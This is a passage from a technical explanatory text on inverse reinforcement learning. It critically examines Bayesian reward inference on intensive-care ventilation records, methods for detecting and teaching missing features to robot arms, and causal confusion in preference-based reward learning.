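The table tennis study inferred several sets of weights from the same rallies, and for some features the weights differed even in sign. This disagreement could not be detected from any single set, because each method returns only one number per feature. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, so a weight that the data determine poorly has a wide range of plausible values. Researchers have since applied the method to intensive-care records to investigate what clinicians are trying to achieve when they sedate patients and take them off ventilators.

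### A probability for every reward

The method applies Bayes' theorem. If O is the record of the expert's states and actions, and R is a candidate reward function, then

P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) × P(R).

P(R), the prior, is how probable the researcher considers R before seeing the record. P(O | R), the likelihood, is how probable the recorded actions would be if R were the expert's reward. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidate rewards add up to 1.

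The likelihood comes from softmax choice. Each recorded step has the probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b, R)),

and the likelihood of the whole record is the product over all steps. Here α measures the expert's consistency, as β did for the editor. Q* is the optimal action value, which is what the expert would collect under R by taking action a now and choosing perfectly afterwards. Maximum causal entropy assumes instead that later choices will be as noisy as the present one.

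The sum in the denominator also depends on R, so a program has to recompute it for every candidate R. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats the sum as a constant. Taken literally, with a uniform prior, that formula would favour the highest possible reward in every state, whatever the expert did, because that maximises every Q*.

A researcher can add outside knowledge through the prior. A uniform prior suits someone who knows nothing about the reward. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated near zero is better. For a task with a goal, the prior can favour rewards at either end of the range.

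The editor's choices between manuscripts illustrate the calculation. In the earlier pairs, the clearer manuscript was also more original by the same amount, so weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) on clarity and originality fitted equally well. If these are the only candidates and each has a prior probability of 1/3, those pairs leave the probabilities unchanged, however many there are. The editor then compares a manuscript that is one point clearer with another that is one point more original, and picks the more original one. The probability of this choice is 50%, 12% and 2% under the three candidates, so their posterior probabilities are 78%, 19% and 3%.

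Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward on a grid and repeatedly proposes a neighbouring one. It moves there if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors. Over a long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Solving the whole decision problem for each proposal would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the current best policy and revises it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

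Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the benefit of inferring a full distribution over rewards with an expert who keeps returning to one state. From that state, the next step leads back to it 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time, so the expert might be pursuing a reward in any of the three. An algorithm that returns only the most probable reward would identify one of these possibilities and omit the other two. The average over the posterior is better for choosing actions, and they prove that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. However, the average can misdescribe the expert, because it suggests a moderate liking for all three states when the expert may care about only one. The full distribution shows the three possibilities as separate explanations.

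In simulations with up to 1,000 states and imperfect agents, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and acting on them lost less value. But a posterior measures uncertainty only within the assumed features and choice model, so it doesn't show whether either is wrong.

### Taking patients off the ventilator

Keeping a patient on a ventilator too long raises the hospital's costs, and taking them off too early risks complications. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer how clinicians weigh these concerns. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and selected 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. They used 566 admissions to fit the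 weights and 141 for testing.

The model divides each stay into ten-minute steps. A state has 13 features, including age, heart rate, oxygen saturation and whether the patient is on the ventilator. An action combines a choice between ventilator on and off with one of four levels of propofol, which makes eight actions. The reward has seven terms, and the inferred weights show how much each one counts:

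| Weight | Term | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Breathing rate, heart rate and blood acidity within a stable range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | Penalty when one of these changes by more than 20% in a step | 0.06 |
| C₃ | Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C₅ | Penalty for being off the ventilator when oxygenation measures are outside the guidelines | 0.08 |
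| C₆ | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C₇ | Penalty for putting the patient back on | 0.02 |

The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each. The researchers took the ranges for the vital signs and oxygenation measures from guidelines at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, although the clinicians whose decisions they studied worked in Boston. They also excluded patients who were on a ventilator for less than 24 hours or whose stay did not end in a successful discharge, so the data contain few, if any, of the decisions followed by the worst outcomes.

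Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, but it did not converge. They attribute this to the feature counts, which depended on how long patients stayed and how often they went on and off the ventilator. A patient who needs one day of ventilation spends 144 steps on the machine, while a patient with severe pneumonia might spend ten days, or 1,440 steps, under the same clinician with the same priorities. They add that a bed shortage can change the length of a stay. Differences in the counts therefore did not distinguish good treatment from bad.

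Bayesian inference avoids this problem because it compares each action with the alternatives in the same state and needs no totals. Yu and colleagues gave all weights the same prior probability. They estimated the action values with fitted Q-iteration, a series of regressions on recorded transitions that needs no model of how patients respond to treatment. Long stays still have more influence than short ones because every ten-minute step counts as separate evidence.

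### Inferred weights against equal weights

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors give higher priority to keeping patients stable and limiting time on the ventilator, because C₁ and C₆ were the largest weights. To test the weights, they computed the best policy under them and counted how often its action matched the clinicians' in the 141 test admissions. They did the same for equal weights and for three sets of random weights.

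| Weights | Both choices match | Ventilator matches | Sedation matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random 1 | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random 2 | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random 3 | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

The inferred weights beat equal weights by 0.4 percentage points. That is about 600 of the 150,100 test steps, or just over half of one average test admission, so a single patient could account for the whole difference. The data are only slightly stronger evidence that clinicians put stability and ventilator time first than that they weight all seven terms equally. Dawes found equal weights similarly hard to beat in psychology.

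The test did not cover the most important question, when to take a patient off the ventilator. Clinicians rarely change the ventilator's status, and the current status is one of the state's features. The training admissions averaged 504 steps, so if the status changes twice in that time, a rule that never changes it would be right 99.6% of the time. Agreement of 99.7% is therefore almost no evidence about the timing of the change. A fairer test would score only the hours around each removal.

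Sedation varies more, but it doesn't distinguish between the sets of weights either. The third random set nearly reverses the inferred priorities, with a weight of only 0.07 on patient stability and 0.26 on the oxygenation penalty, and it matched the clinicians' sedation decisions 54.1% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also compared the weights on subgroups of the test data. They labelled admissions "expert" if the patient needed only one intubation and passed the breathing trials that precede removal of the tube. The inferred weights matched 44.5% of sedation choices in these admissions, and equal weights matched 44.4%. For patients who needed more than one intubation, the figures were 63.4% and 62.8%. If the weights described what good clinicians value, they should agree better with the choices in the expert admissions. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer.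 But patients may need a second intubation because they are sicker, not because their clinicians are worse, and sicker patients may receive steadier sedation, which is easier to predict.

Yu and colleagues report only the values at which the weights "finally stabilized", but a posterior distribution over the weights would have been useful. With a uniform prior, the posterior odds between two sets of weights equal the ratio of the probabilities they give to the clinicians' actions. Comparing the inferred weights with equal weights in this way would show how strongly the data favour the inferred ones. Samples from the posterior would also show which weights could change a lot without making those actions less probable.

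### Why the size of a weight does not show its priority

Even if the data had clearly favoured the inferred weights, their sizes would be hard to interpret. The reward for removing the ventilator applies once per removal, while the term for staying on it applies every ten minutes, so an hour on the ventilator contributes 6 × 0.28 = 1.68, about nine times the 0.18 for removing it. Stability is also split between two terms. The weight on staying within range rose from 0.14 to 0.26, but the weight on sudden changes fell to 0.06, so their total rose only from 0.29 to 0.32.

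Other weights are ambiguous because of potential-based shaping. If states in which the patient is off the ventilator have a potential of 0.2, all other states have a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99, shaping raises C₃ from 0.18 to about 0.38 and C₇ from 0.02 to 0.22, and lowers C₄ by 0.002. The best policy stays the same because the extra penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator cancels the extra reward for taking the patient off. The tiny value of C₇ is therefore not evidence that clinicians care little about reintubating a patient.

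The largest weight, C₆, is also in doubt. Yu and colleagues describe it as the penalty for time on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would reward staying on the ventilator. They restricted all weights to values between 0 and 1, so the inference could not have corrected a wrong sign.

The agreement figures fit the printed formula better than the description. If C₆ is a reward, the inferred and equal weights give no incentive to take patients off early, because C₆ is at least as large as C₄, the reward for staying off. All three random sets give that incentive, and all three matched the clinicians' ventilator choices less than half the time. If C₆ is a cost, every set favours being off the ventilator. The advantage per step would be 0.29 for equal weights and 0.26 for the first random set, so it is hard to see why equal weights matched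 99.6% of ventilator choices and the random set only 45.7%. Five sets of weights are too few to show which reading is right, and the sign may be a misprint. But if the researchers ran the formula as printed, the largest weight means the opposite of what they concluded.

### Feature importance is not a reward weight

The study's abstract also claims that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to oxygenation. This claim rests on feature importance rather than on the reward weights. Feature importance measures how much each of the 13 state features contributes to the fitted model's estimates of action values.

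The difference is clearest for age, which was one of the three most important features, along with heart rate and breathing rate, even though the reward has no term for it. A patient's age may help predict how well a treatment will work without being something the clinician values.

The importance scores also can't be evidence of the preferences behind the clinicians' choices, because equal weights produced nearly the same pattern. Yu and colleagues chose those weights without looking at any clinician's decisions. The abstract contrasts the result with "previous RL methods" that emphasised oxygenation, but in the study only the three sets of random weights did so.

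Later work has nevertheless treated the weights as a finding about clinicians. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study of how to combine patients' and clinicians' preferences, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) say that Yu and colleagues inferred clinicians' implicit trade-offs from treatment records.

### Information that the clinician had and the record lacks

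Even a complete database of measurements omits much of what a clinician sees at the bedside. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. Every decision is correct, but the dataset does not include blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would therefore rate B as better and treat the choices of A as mistakes. Under softmax choice, it would give B an advantage of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for every patient, including those for whom A is right.

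Benac and colleagues do not try to reconstruct the missing information. They ask how much the reward would have to change from one patient to another for all the decisions to look sensible. Each patient's record n gets its own adjustment zₙ, and the aim is to

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to the total mismatch between recorded and optimal actions being at most ζ.

Here ‖zₙ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the adjustments, and ζ is the mismatch the researcher will tolerate. In the blood-pressure example, patients who received B need no adjustment. For each of the others, adding about 2.2 to the reward of A changes the odds from three to one against A to three to one in favour. The average adjustment over all patients is about 0.55.

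For the size of an adjustment to mean anything, it must not depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If the model could multiply z by a free weight, it could make z as small as it liked and compensate with a larger weight. Benac and colleagues therefore add the adjustments directly to the reward:

r(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + Σₖ κ(s, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

The base reward r̄ is the same for all patients. Each κ is a bump centred on a point μₖ among the recorded states, so an adjustment affects only patients whose measurements are close to that point. zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is the amount the bump adds to the reward of action a for patient n. One adjustment can influence many decisions in the same record but counts only once towards the total.

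The fitting has two phases:

1. With all adjustments at zero, the algorithm fits the base reward and the action values to the recorded actions. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and explains as much as the recorded data allow.
2. The algorithm freezes the base reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the action values for zero adjustment close to those from the first phase, so any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

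If the algorithm fitted everything at once, it could use the adjustments to explain behaviour that the recorded features already account for.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, simulated agents turned left or right at certain points according to hidden information. The cancer data came from a simulator in which a doctor decides each month, for 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The hospital data were hourly records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and the actions were a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. The researchers could control how much information was missing by hiding some features.

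| Data | Available to the algorithm | Actions matched without adjustments | With adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked decisions | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate decisions | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
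| Simulated cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden information matters. The adjustment was about the same size whether one hidden fact determined a single turn, as in the first task, or both turns, as in the second. Two separate hidden facts required an adjustment more than twice as large. In the cancer and intensive-care data, the adjustment grew when the researchers hid useful features. Adding uninformative features to the intensive-care data hardly changed it, so the adjustment reflects more than the number of missing columns. In the cancer data,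 the adjustments were largest where they should be, around the months in which the base reward predicted treatment badly.

The match of about 90% in intensive care needs more caution, because the algorithm fits each patient's adjustment to the same actions it is then scored on, with up to 120 adjustable numbers per patient (30 bumps for each of four actions). It could not do this for a new patient whose treatment is still unknown, so the figure is not held-out agreement. Benac and colleagues nevertheless compare it favourably with earlier methods, which matched 50% to 60% of actions on the same task. The algorithm matched slightly more actions when it was given only the time than when it had all the recorded features. Larger adjustments made up for the missing data, so their size is more informative than the match rate.

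That size still depends on how the researchers set up the model, including how consistent they assume the experts are, so it is safest to compare sizes only within one dataset. The method would also need far more data if patients had many more recorded features, because the bumps would have to cover a much larger space.

### If the experts are not near-optimal

The calculation assumes that the experts choose almost optimally, given what they know. Benac and colleagues say that this is a prior belief and that someone who trusts the data more than the doctors would reach the other conclusion. If the doctors in the blood-pressure example had carelessly chosen A for a random quarter of their patients, and each record contained only one decision, the dataset would look the same. The method would produce the same average adjustment of 0.55, even though no information was missing.

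Longer records help somewhat, because careless errors scattered over a patient's stay would take many separate adjustments to explain, while a lasting fact about the patient might take only one. But a doctor with a consistent bad habit looks the same in the records as one responding to something the database omits. The adjustment is therefore the least missing information that would justify the decisions, and it does not show whether that information exists. Such systematic errors are a problem for every method that infers rewards from behaviour.

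In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), a group that included two of the same researchers, made the opposite assumption, that large departures from what other clinicians do are errors. They first used maximum entropy to fit a reward to the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then ranked the records by how far the treatment fell short of the best action under that reward, discarded the worst half and refitted the reward. In the blood-pressure example, this procedure would tend to discard the records of patients who correctly received A and make B look even better.

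Bovenzi and colleagues found no relation between which records the procedure discarded and which patients died in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). This gives no support for calling the discarded decisions errors, though it doesn't prove they were good either, because death, as the researchers point out, is a crude measure of treatment.

The choice of assumption can change the conclusion about fairness. Bovenzi and colleagues found that, among patients with low blood pressure, treatment fell further short of the consensus for Black patients than for white patients, by about 0.01 on a scale where rewards range from −1 to 1. They interpret this as a possible disparity in care. But the same gap could arise if doctors were adapting correctly to a medical difference between the groups that the record left out. Neither method can distinguish between these explanations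 without information from outside the record.

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplements the data with a clinical rule for identifying decisions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident. The method learns a poor treatment policy from these decisions and a good one from the rest, then mixes the two to make a policy of middling quality. It then learns a reward that ranks the good policy above the middling one and the middling one above the poor one. This avoids assuming that all clinicians are nearly optimal, but the reward now depends on the researchers' rule for recognising a bad decision.

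### Asking the clinicians

The most direct way to check whether inferred weights describe clinicians' priorities is to show clinicians the weights. Yu and colleagues took clinicians' advice on what the reward should contain but do not report asking any clinician whether the inferred weights were right.

In more recent work, clinicians have checked the information from which an algorithm learns a reward, rather than the reward itself. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read patients' discharge summaries and score each hospital stay from 1 (death after a rapid decline) to 5 (a good recovery). They then applied a softmax choice model to pairs of stays to learn a reward under which stays with higher scores earn more in total. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries.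 Their agreement with the language model was 0.910, where 1 is perfect, nearly as high as their agreement with one another (0.917).

This shows that the language model read the summaries much as clinicians would. It doesn't show that clinicians would accept the reward, which assigns a number to every combination of a patient's condition and treatment. For less severely ill patients, for example, the learned reward was lower for higher doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Tan and colleagues consider this clinically plausible, and it may be. But doctors also give higher doses to patients who look sicker than their measurements suggest. If those patients recover less well, the reward will penalise the dose for an illness that the record doesn't show. An intensive-care doctor might notice this when asked about particular cases, but couldn't notice it from scoring the summaries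 alone.

When Harries's doctors explained their decisions, they revealed motives that were not apparent from their weights. Researchers could therefore look for patients for whom the inferred weights and equal weights lead to different sedation recommendations, and ask intensive-care doctors what they would do and why. The answers would be better evidence than another half-point of agreement with old records, and the doctors might mention something that the database never recorded. If the two sets of weights almost always lead to the same recommendation, the doctors' choices could not show which set fits better either.

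## A robot arm taught with a feature missing

Researchers could not tell from intensive-care records whether clinicians had acted on something the database left out. With a robot arm, they can tell people what to teach, leave the relevant feature out of the robot's reward, and see what the robot learns instead. In most of the experiments, the arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it.

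### A push that changes the wrong weight

A person who dislikes the arm's path can push it, and the robot can treat the push as evidence about the reward. The program estimates what the whole path would look like if it followed the push, then updates the weights:

new w = old w + α (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α is the step size. This is the maximum-entropy update from the taxi study, except that the corrected path replaces the drivers' trips and the planned path replaces the model's average.

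Suppose the robot's reward has only two features, the hand's height above the table and its distance from the table's long centre line. Both have a weight of −1, so the robot keeps the cup low and central. The planned path has ten points, each 0.2 metres high and 0.1 metres from the centre line, and it passes over the laptop. The person pushes the arm 0.2 metres along the table to get it clear. Because of the way the arm is jointed, the hand also drifts 0.1 metres outwards and 0.05 metres up. With α = 0.5, the update is:

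| Feature | Total, planned path | Total, corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Distance from the centre line | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Moving along the table changes neither feature, so the part of the push that the person intended has no effect on the weights. The accidental drift halves the penalty for straying from the centre line, and a second push like this one would remove the penalty altogether. The robot could then carry cups near the table's edge without penalty, even with the laptop put away, and it still wouldn't have learned to avoid laptops.

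### Detecting a poor fit

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) proposed that the robot should check whether its features can explain the person's behaviour. The robot estimates β, the consistency parameter of softmax choice, together with the feature weights. If the behaviour looks nearly optimal under some set of weights, those weights become probable, with a high β. If it looks random under every set of weights, β is low for all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing.

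For full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish, the method works as follows:

1. List the candidates. Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights on three features (efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the sets of weights have the same length, because otherwise a larger weight could make up for a smaller β.
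2. Generate alternative paths, 1,500 in this case, to compare with the demonstration.
3. Calculate how probable the demonstration is under each of the 171 combinations, and update their probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
4. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, stop and ask the person for clarification.

When β is close to zero, every path is about equally probable whatever the weights are. The demonstration then hardly changes the robot's beliefs about the weights, which is better than learning something false.

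This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, the researchers compare the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. In the example, the push has components of 4 along the table, 2 outwards and 1 up, so ‖u‖² = 21. A push without the movement along the table would have the same effect on both features, so ‖u*‖² = 5. With k = 3 and λ = 1, β̂ is about 0.09. If someone wanted the hand higher and further out and pushed it there almost directly, with components of 0.5, 2 and 1, β̂ would be 6.

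The program then multiplies the update by the probability that the known features explain the push. If that probability is 10%, the weight on distance from the centre line moves only from −1 to −0.95.

In a study, 12 people each corrected the arm in four tasks, and the robot lacked the relevant feature in two of them. In those two, estimating β kept the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001), but it made no difference in the other two. Participants noticed less unintended learning with this method (p = 0.005). They did not find that the robot understood or completed the task better, which is unsurprising because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

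### A missing feature or an unsteady hand

A low β can also mean that the teacher is careless or finds the arm hard to control, so it cannot by itself show whether the features or the teacher are at fault. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to keep the cup away from the laptop, a feature on the robot's list. Ten of the demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights, and the other two came too close to the laptop. The most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together.

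One way to separate the two explanations is to compare the teacher's pushes with other people's. The researchers first collected corrections from 12 other people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain and which they couldn't, and they recorded the usual values of β̂ for each kind. The comparison works only if later users are about as consistent as the first group.

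Another way to tell careless errors from an omitted preference is to combine demonstrations, assuming that the errors vary from one to the next while the preference persists. The 12 people also demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. By the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Each demonstration looked noisy on its own, but all 12 together indicated the correct weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list of features, combining the demonstrations only made a low β more certain.

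But people can also make the same error. Most people lowered the cup gradually, perhaps because they like smooth movement, in which case this was a preference and not an error. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong set of features from a wrong choice model.

The method can also overlook a missing feature. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Only paths from participants who ignored the laptop reduced this confidence. A longer list of features makes the problem worse, because some combination of them will fit almost any single demonstration.

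Even a listed feature can be hard to interpret. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Only the product of a feature's β and its weight affects behaviour, so someone who doesn't care about the laptop looks the same as someone who forgot about it. The robot resolves this by naming the doubtful feature and asking for new demonstrations.

### Teaching the missing feature

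In the 2020 study, a robot that detected a poor fit could only learn less from the input or stop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets a person help the robot add the missing feature to its list. The person provides feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

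A neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace. For each pair of states in a trace, a softmax over their φ values gives the probability P that the earlier state has more of the feature than the later one. The ordering loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs, so it is small when φ falls steadily along every trace. A second loss penalises differences in φ between the starts of traces and between their ends, to encourage all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value.

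People therefore don't need to assign numbers, which they do unreliably. A trace of 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. These pairs contain much less information than 4,650 separate judgments would, because they come from only ten movements. They also give only an order, so the network largely determines how quickly closeness falls off between the start and the end of a trace.

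The new feature then joins the list with a weight of zero, and the program returns to the unexplained push. It updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. In the example, if the total closeness to the laptop falls from 5 on the planned path to 2 on the corrected one, the weight on closeness becomes 0.5 × (2 − 5) = −1.5, and the two original weights stay at −1. If the program updated every weight, the accidental drift would have changed the original two again, even though the robot now has the right feature.

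### Expert and non-expert teachers

Deep maximum-entropy inference, the alternative to teaching features, uses complete demonstrations to train a neural network to compute the whole reward from the positions of the robot's joints and the objects. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, compared the two approaches by measuring how far each learned reward was from the true one across 10,000 positions of the arm.

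| Who taught the features | What they taught | Difference in error between the methods |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | One missing feature | Feature traces better, F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001 |
| 12 non-experts | One missing feature | Feature traces better, F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001 |
| An expert | All features, from scratch | Feature traces better, F(1, 535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001 |
| 12 non-experts | All features, from scratch | No significant difference |

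The F statistic compares the difference between the methods with the scatter in the results, so a high value means a clear difference but not necessarily a large one. For the expert, the scatter comes from retraining the networks on different samples of the same person's data, so the value of 335.5 does not show how much the result would vary between experts.

Because of the pandemic, the non-experts made their traces by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, while the competing method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. Despite this disadvantage, their traces were good enough to supply one missing feature. When non-experts supplied all the features, the errors apparently added up and cancelled the advantage over the competing method. Even the expert's traces had no clear advantage when the reward depended only on height above the table, which the competing network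 could learn from enough demonstrations.

The researchers told the non-experts which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like, and an expert provided the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights. All 12 non-experts also had technical backgrounds. The study shows that people with such backgrounds can demonstrate a feature they have been given, but it doesn't show that they can work out which feature the robot lacks. A feature such as comfort might be hard to demonstrate at all.

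### Features that matter only in some contexts

A robot can have the right feature and still misjudge when that feature matters. For example, distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. With a single weight on distance, the robot can only learn a compromise that is too cautious around a cold stove and not cautious enough around a hot one. The taxi model had the same problem with roads that drivers avoid only at rush hour.

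Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, replace each feature φ with a calibrated feature φ′, a neural network that takes both the original feature and the full state as input:

φ′(s) = g(φ(s), s).

When the stove is off, for example, g should give every distance the same value. To train g, a person compares pairs of situations and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

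Behaviour alone cannot show whether context changes the feature or its weight, because a hot stove that makes distance count ten times as much has the same effect on the reward either way. Separating the two is useful because the robot can reuse what it has learned about stoves for people who balance safety and speed differently. In simulations, rewards built on calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten queries. These counts exclude the earlier questions used to learn the features, and both methods had the same number of those.

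Twelve people then taught the robot how its distance from a person should depend on the sharpness of the utensil it was carrying, and how its distance from a stove should depend on the heat. Each participant answered 100 queries per feature. The researchers trained one version of each feature on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. Participants rated how well these versions and the original feature matched their preferences, without knowing which was which.

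The number of queries had a clear effect on the ratings (F(3, 33) = 19.49, p < 0.001). All three calibrated versions were rated significantly higher than the original feature, and 50 queries significantly higher than 25. The ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. Fifty answers may be enough, or 12 participants may be too few to reveal a smaller improvement. The ratings are a fairly weak test, because participants judged displays of the learned features rather than the behaviour of a robot that used them.

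The participants' preferences varied a lot. For distance from a person, six of the 12 shared one general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version. A feature learned from everyone's answers together would have been wrong, at least in detail, for about half of them.

The method still depends on asking about the right situations. In the simulations, where heat and fullness varied continuously, randomly chosen pairs sometimes missed the important cases, and the learned feature still mattered when it should not have, with the stove off or the cup empty.

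### A surplus feature that predicts the right answers

Giving the robot every available measurement and letting it learn which ones matter reduces the risk of omitting something the person cares about, but it can make training harder. In the feature-trace experiments, Bobu and colleagues had trouble training the network on positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so they gave it only one or the other.

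Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this fault systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause. The researchers used three simulated tasks with known rewards: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. For each task, they trained a neural network on 52,326 pairwise comparisons generated from the true reward and checked its agreement with 1,770 held-out comparisons of other trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximised the learned reward.

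| Task | Held-out agreement | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the policy search did not cause the failure.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward depends on −|y|, but the network learned something closer to −y. The two are identical when y is positive, so held-out comparisons of spoons in front of the face cannot distinguish them. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward over all positions, so training on −y moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, whereas training on −|y| would stop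 it at the mouth. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the learned reward is 20 and the true reward is −20.

In the reaching task, the network gave a small positive weight to the arm's speed, because speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the training data. At ordinary speeds, this weight hardly affected any comparison. The optimised policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the training data, so even a small weight produced a large reward. Removing joint angles and speeds from the input greatly improved performance. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had learned its effect on reward incorrectly.

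Held-out agreement doesn't even reliably show which of two learned rewards is better. Some networks with 99.5% agreement led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% agreement that were trained on less data. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated judge choose by softmax instead of always picking the better trajectory, agreement on the test set did not fall, but the resulting policies were far worse.

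Missing and surplus features can also occur together. When the researchers removed information about the food from the network's input in the feeding task, the network put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and on irrelevant arm movements. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

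These experiments used small networks, and their success rates are now of historical interest, but larger networks would not remove the ambiguity in the data. Tien and colleagues tried one penalty for straying from the training data, and the robot performed even worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) continued this work under the name reward confusion.

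A more recent approach breaks the correlation by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from everything nearby. With a cup beside the laptop, none of the four models they tested could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, so that its distance from the arm varied separately from the cup's, just as clarity and originality had to vary separately before the editor's weights became clear. One model then learned roughly the right feature, with the help of hand-built inputs that describe each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Two models that had to infer these relations learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original feature-trace network did not connect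 the feature with the laptop. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and have yet to test whether other people would think of moving the laptop instead of the arm.

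## A simulated car that asks which of two drives is better

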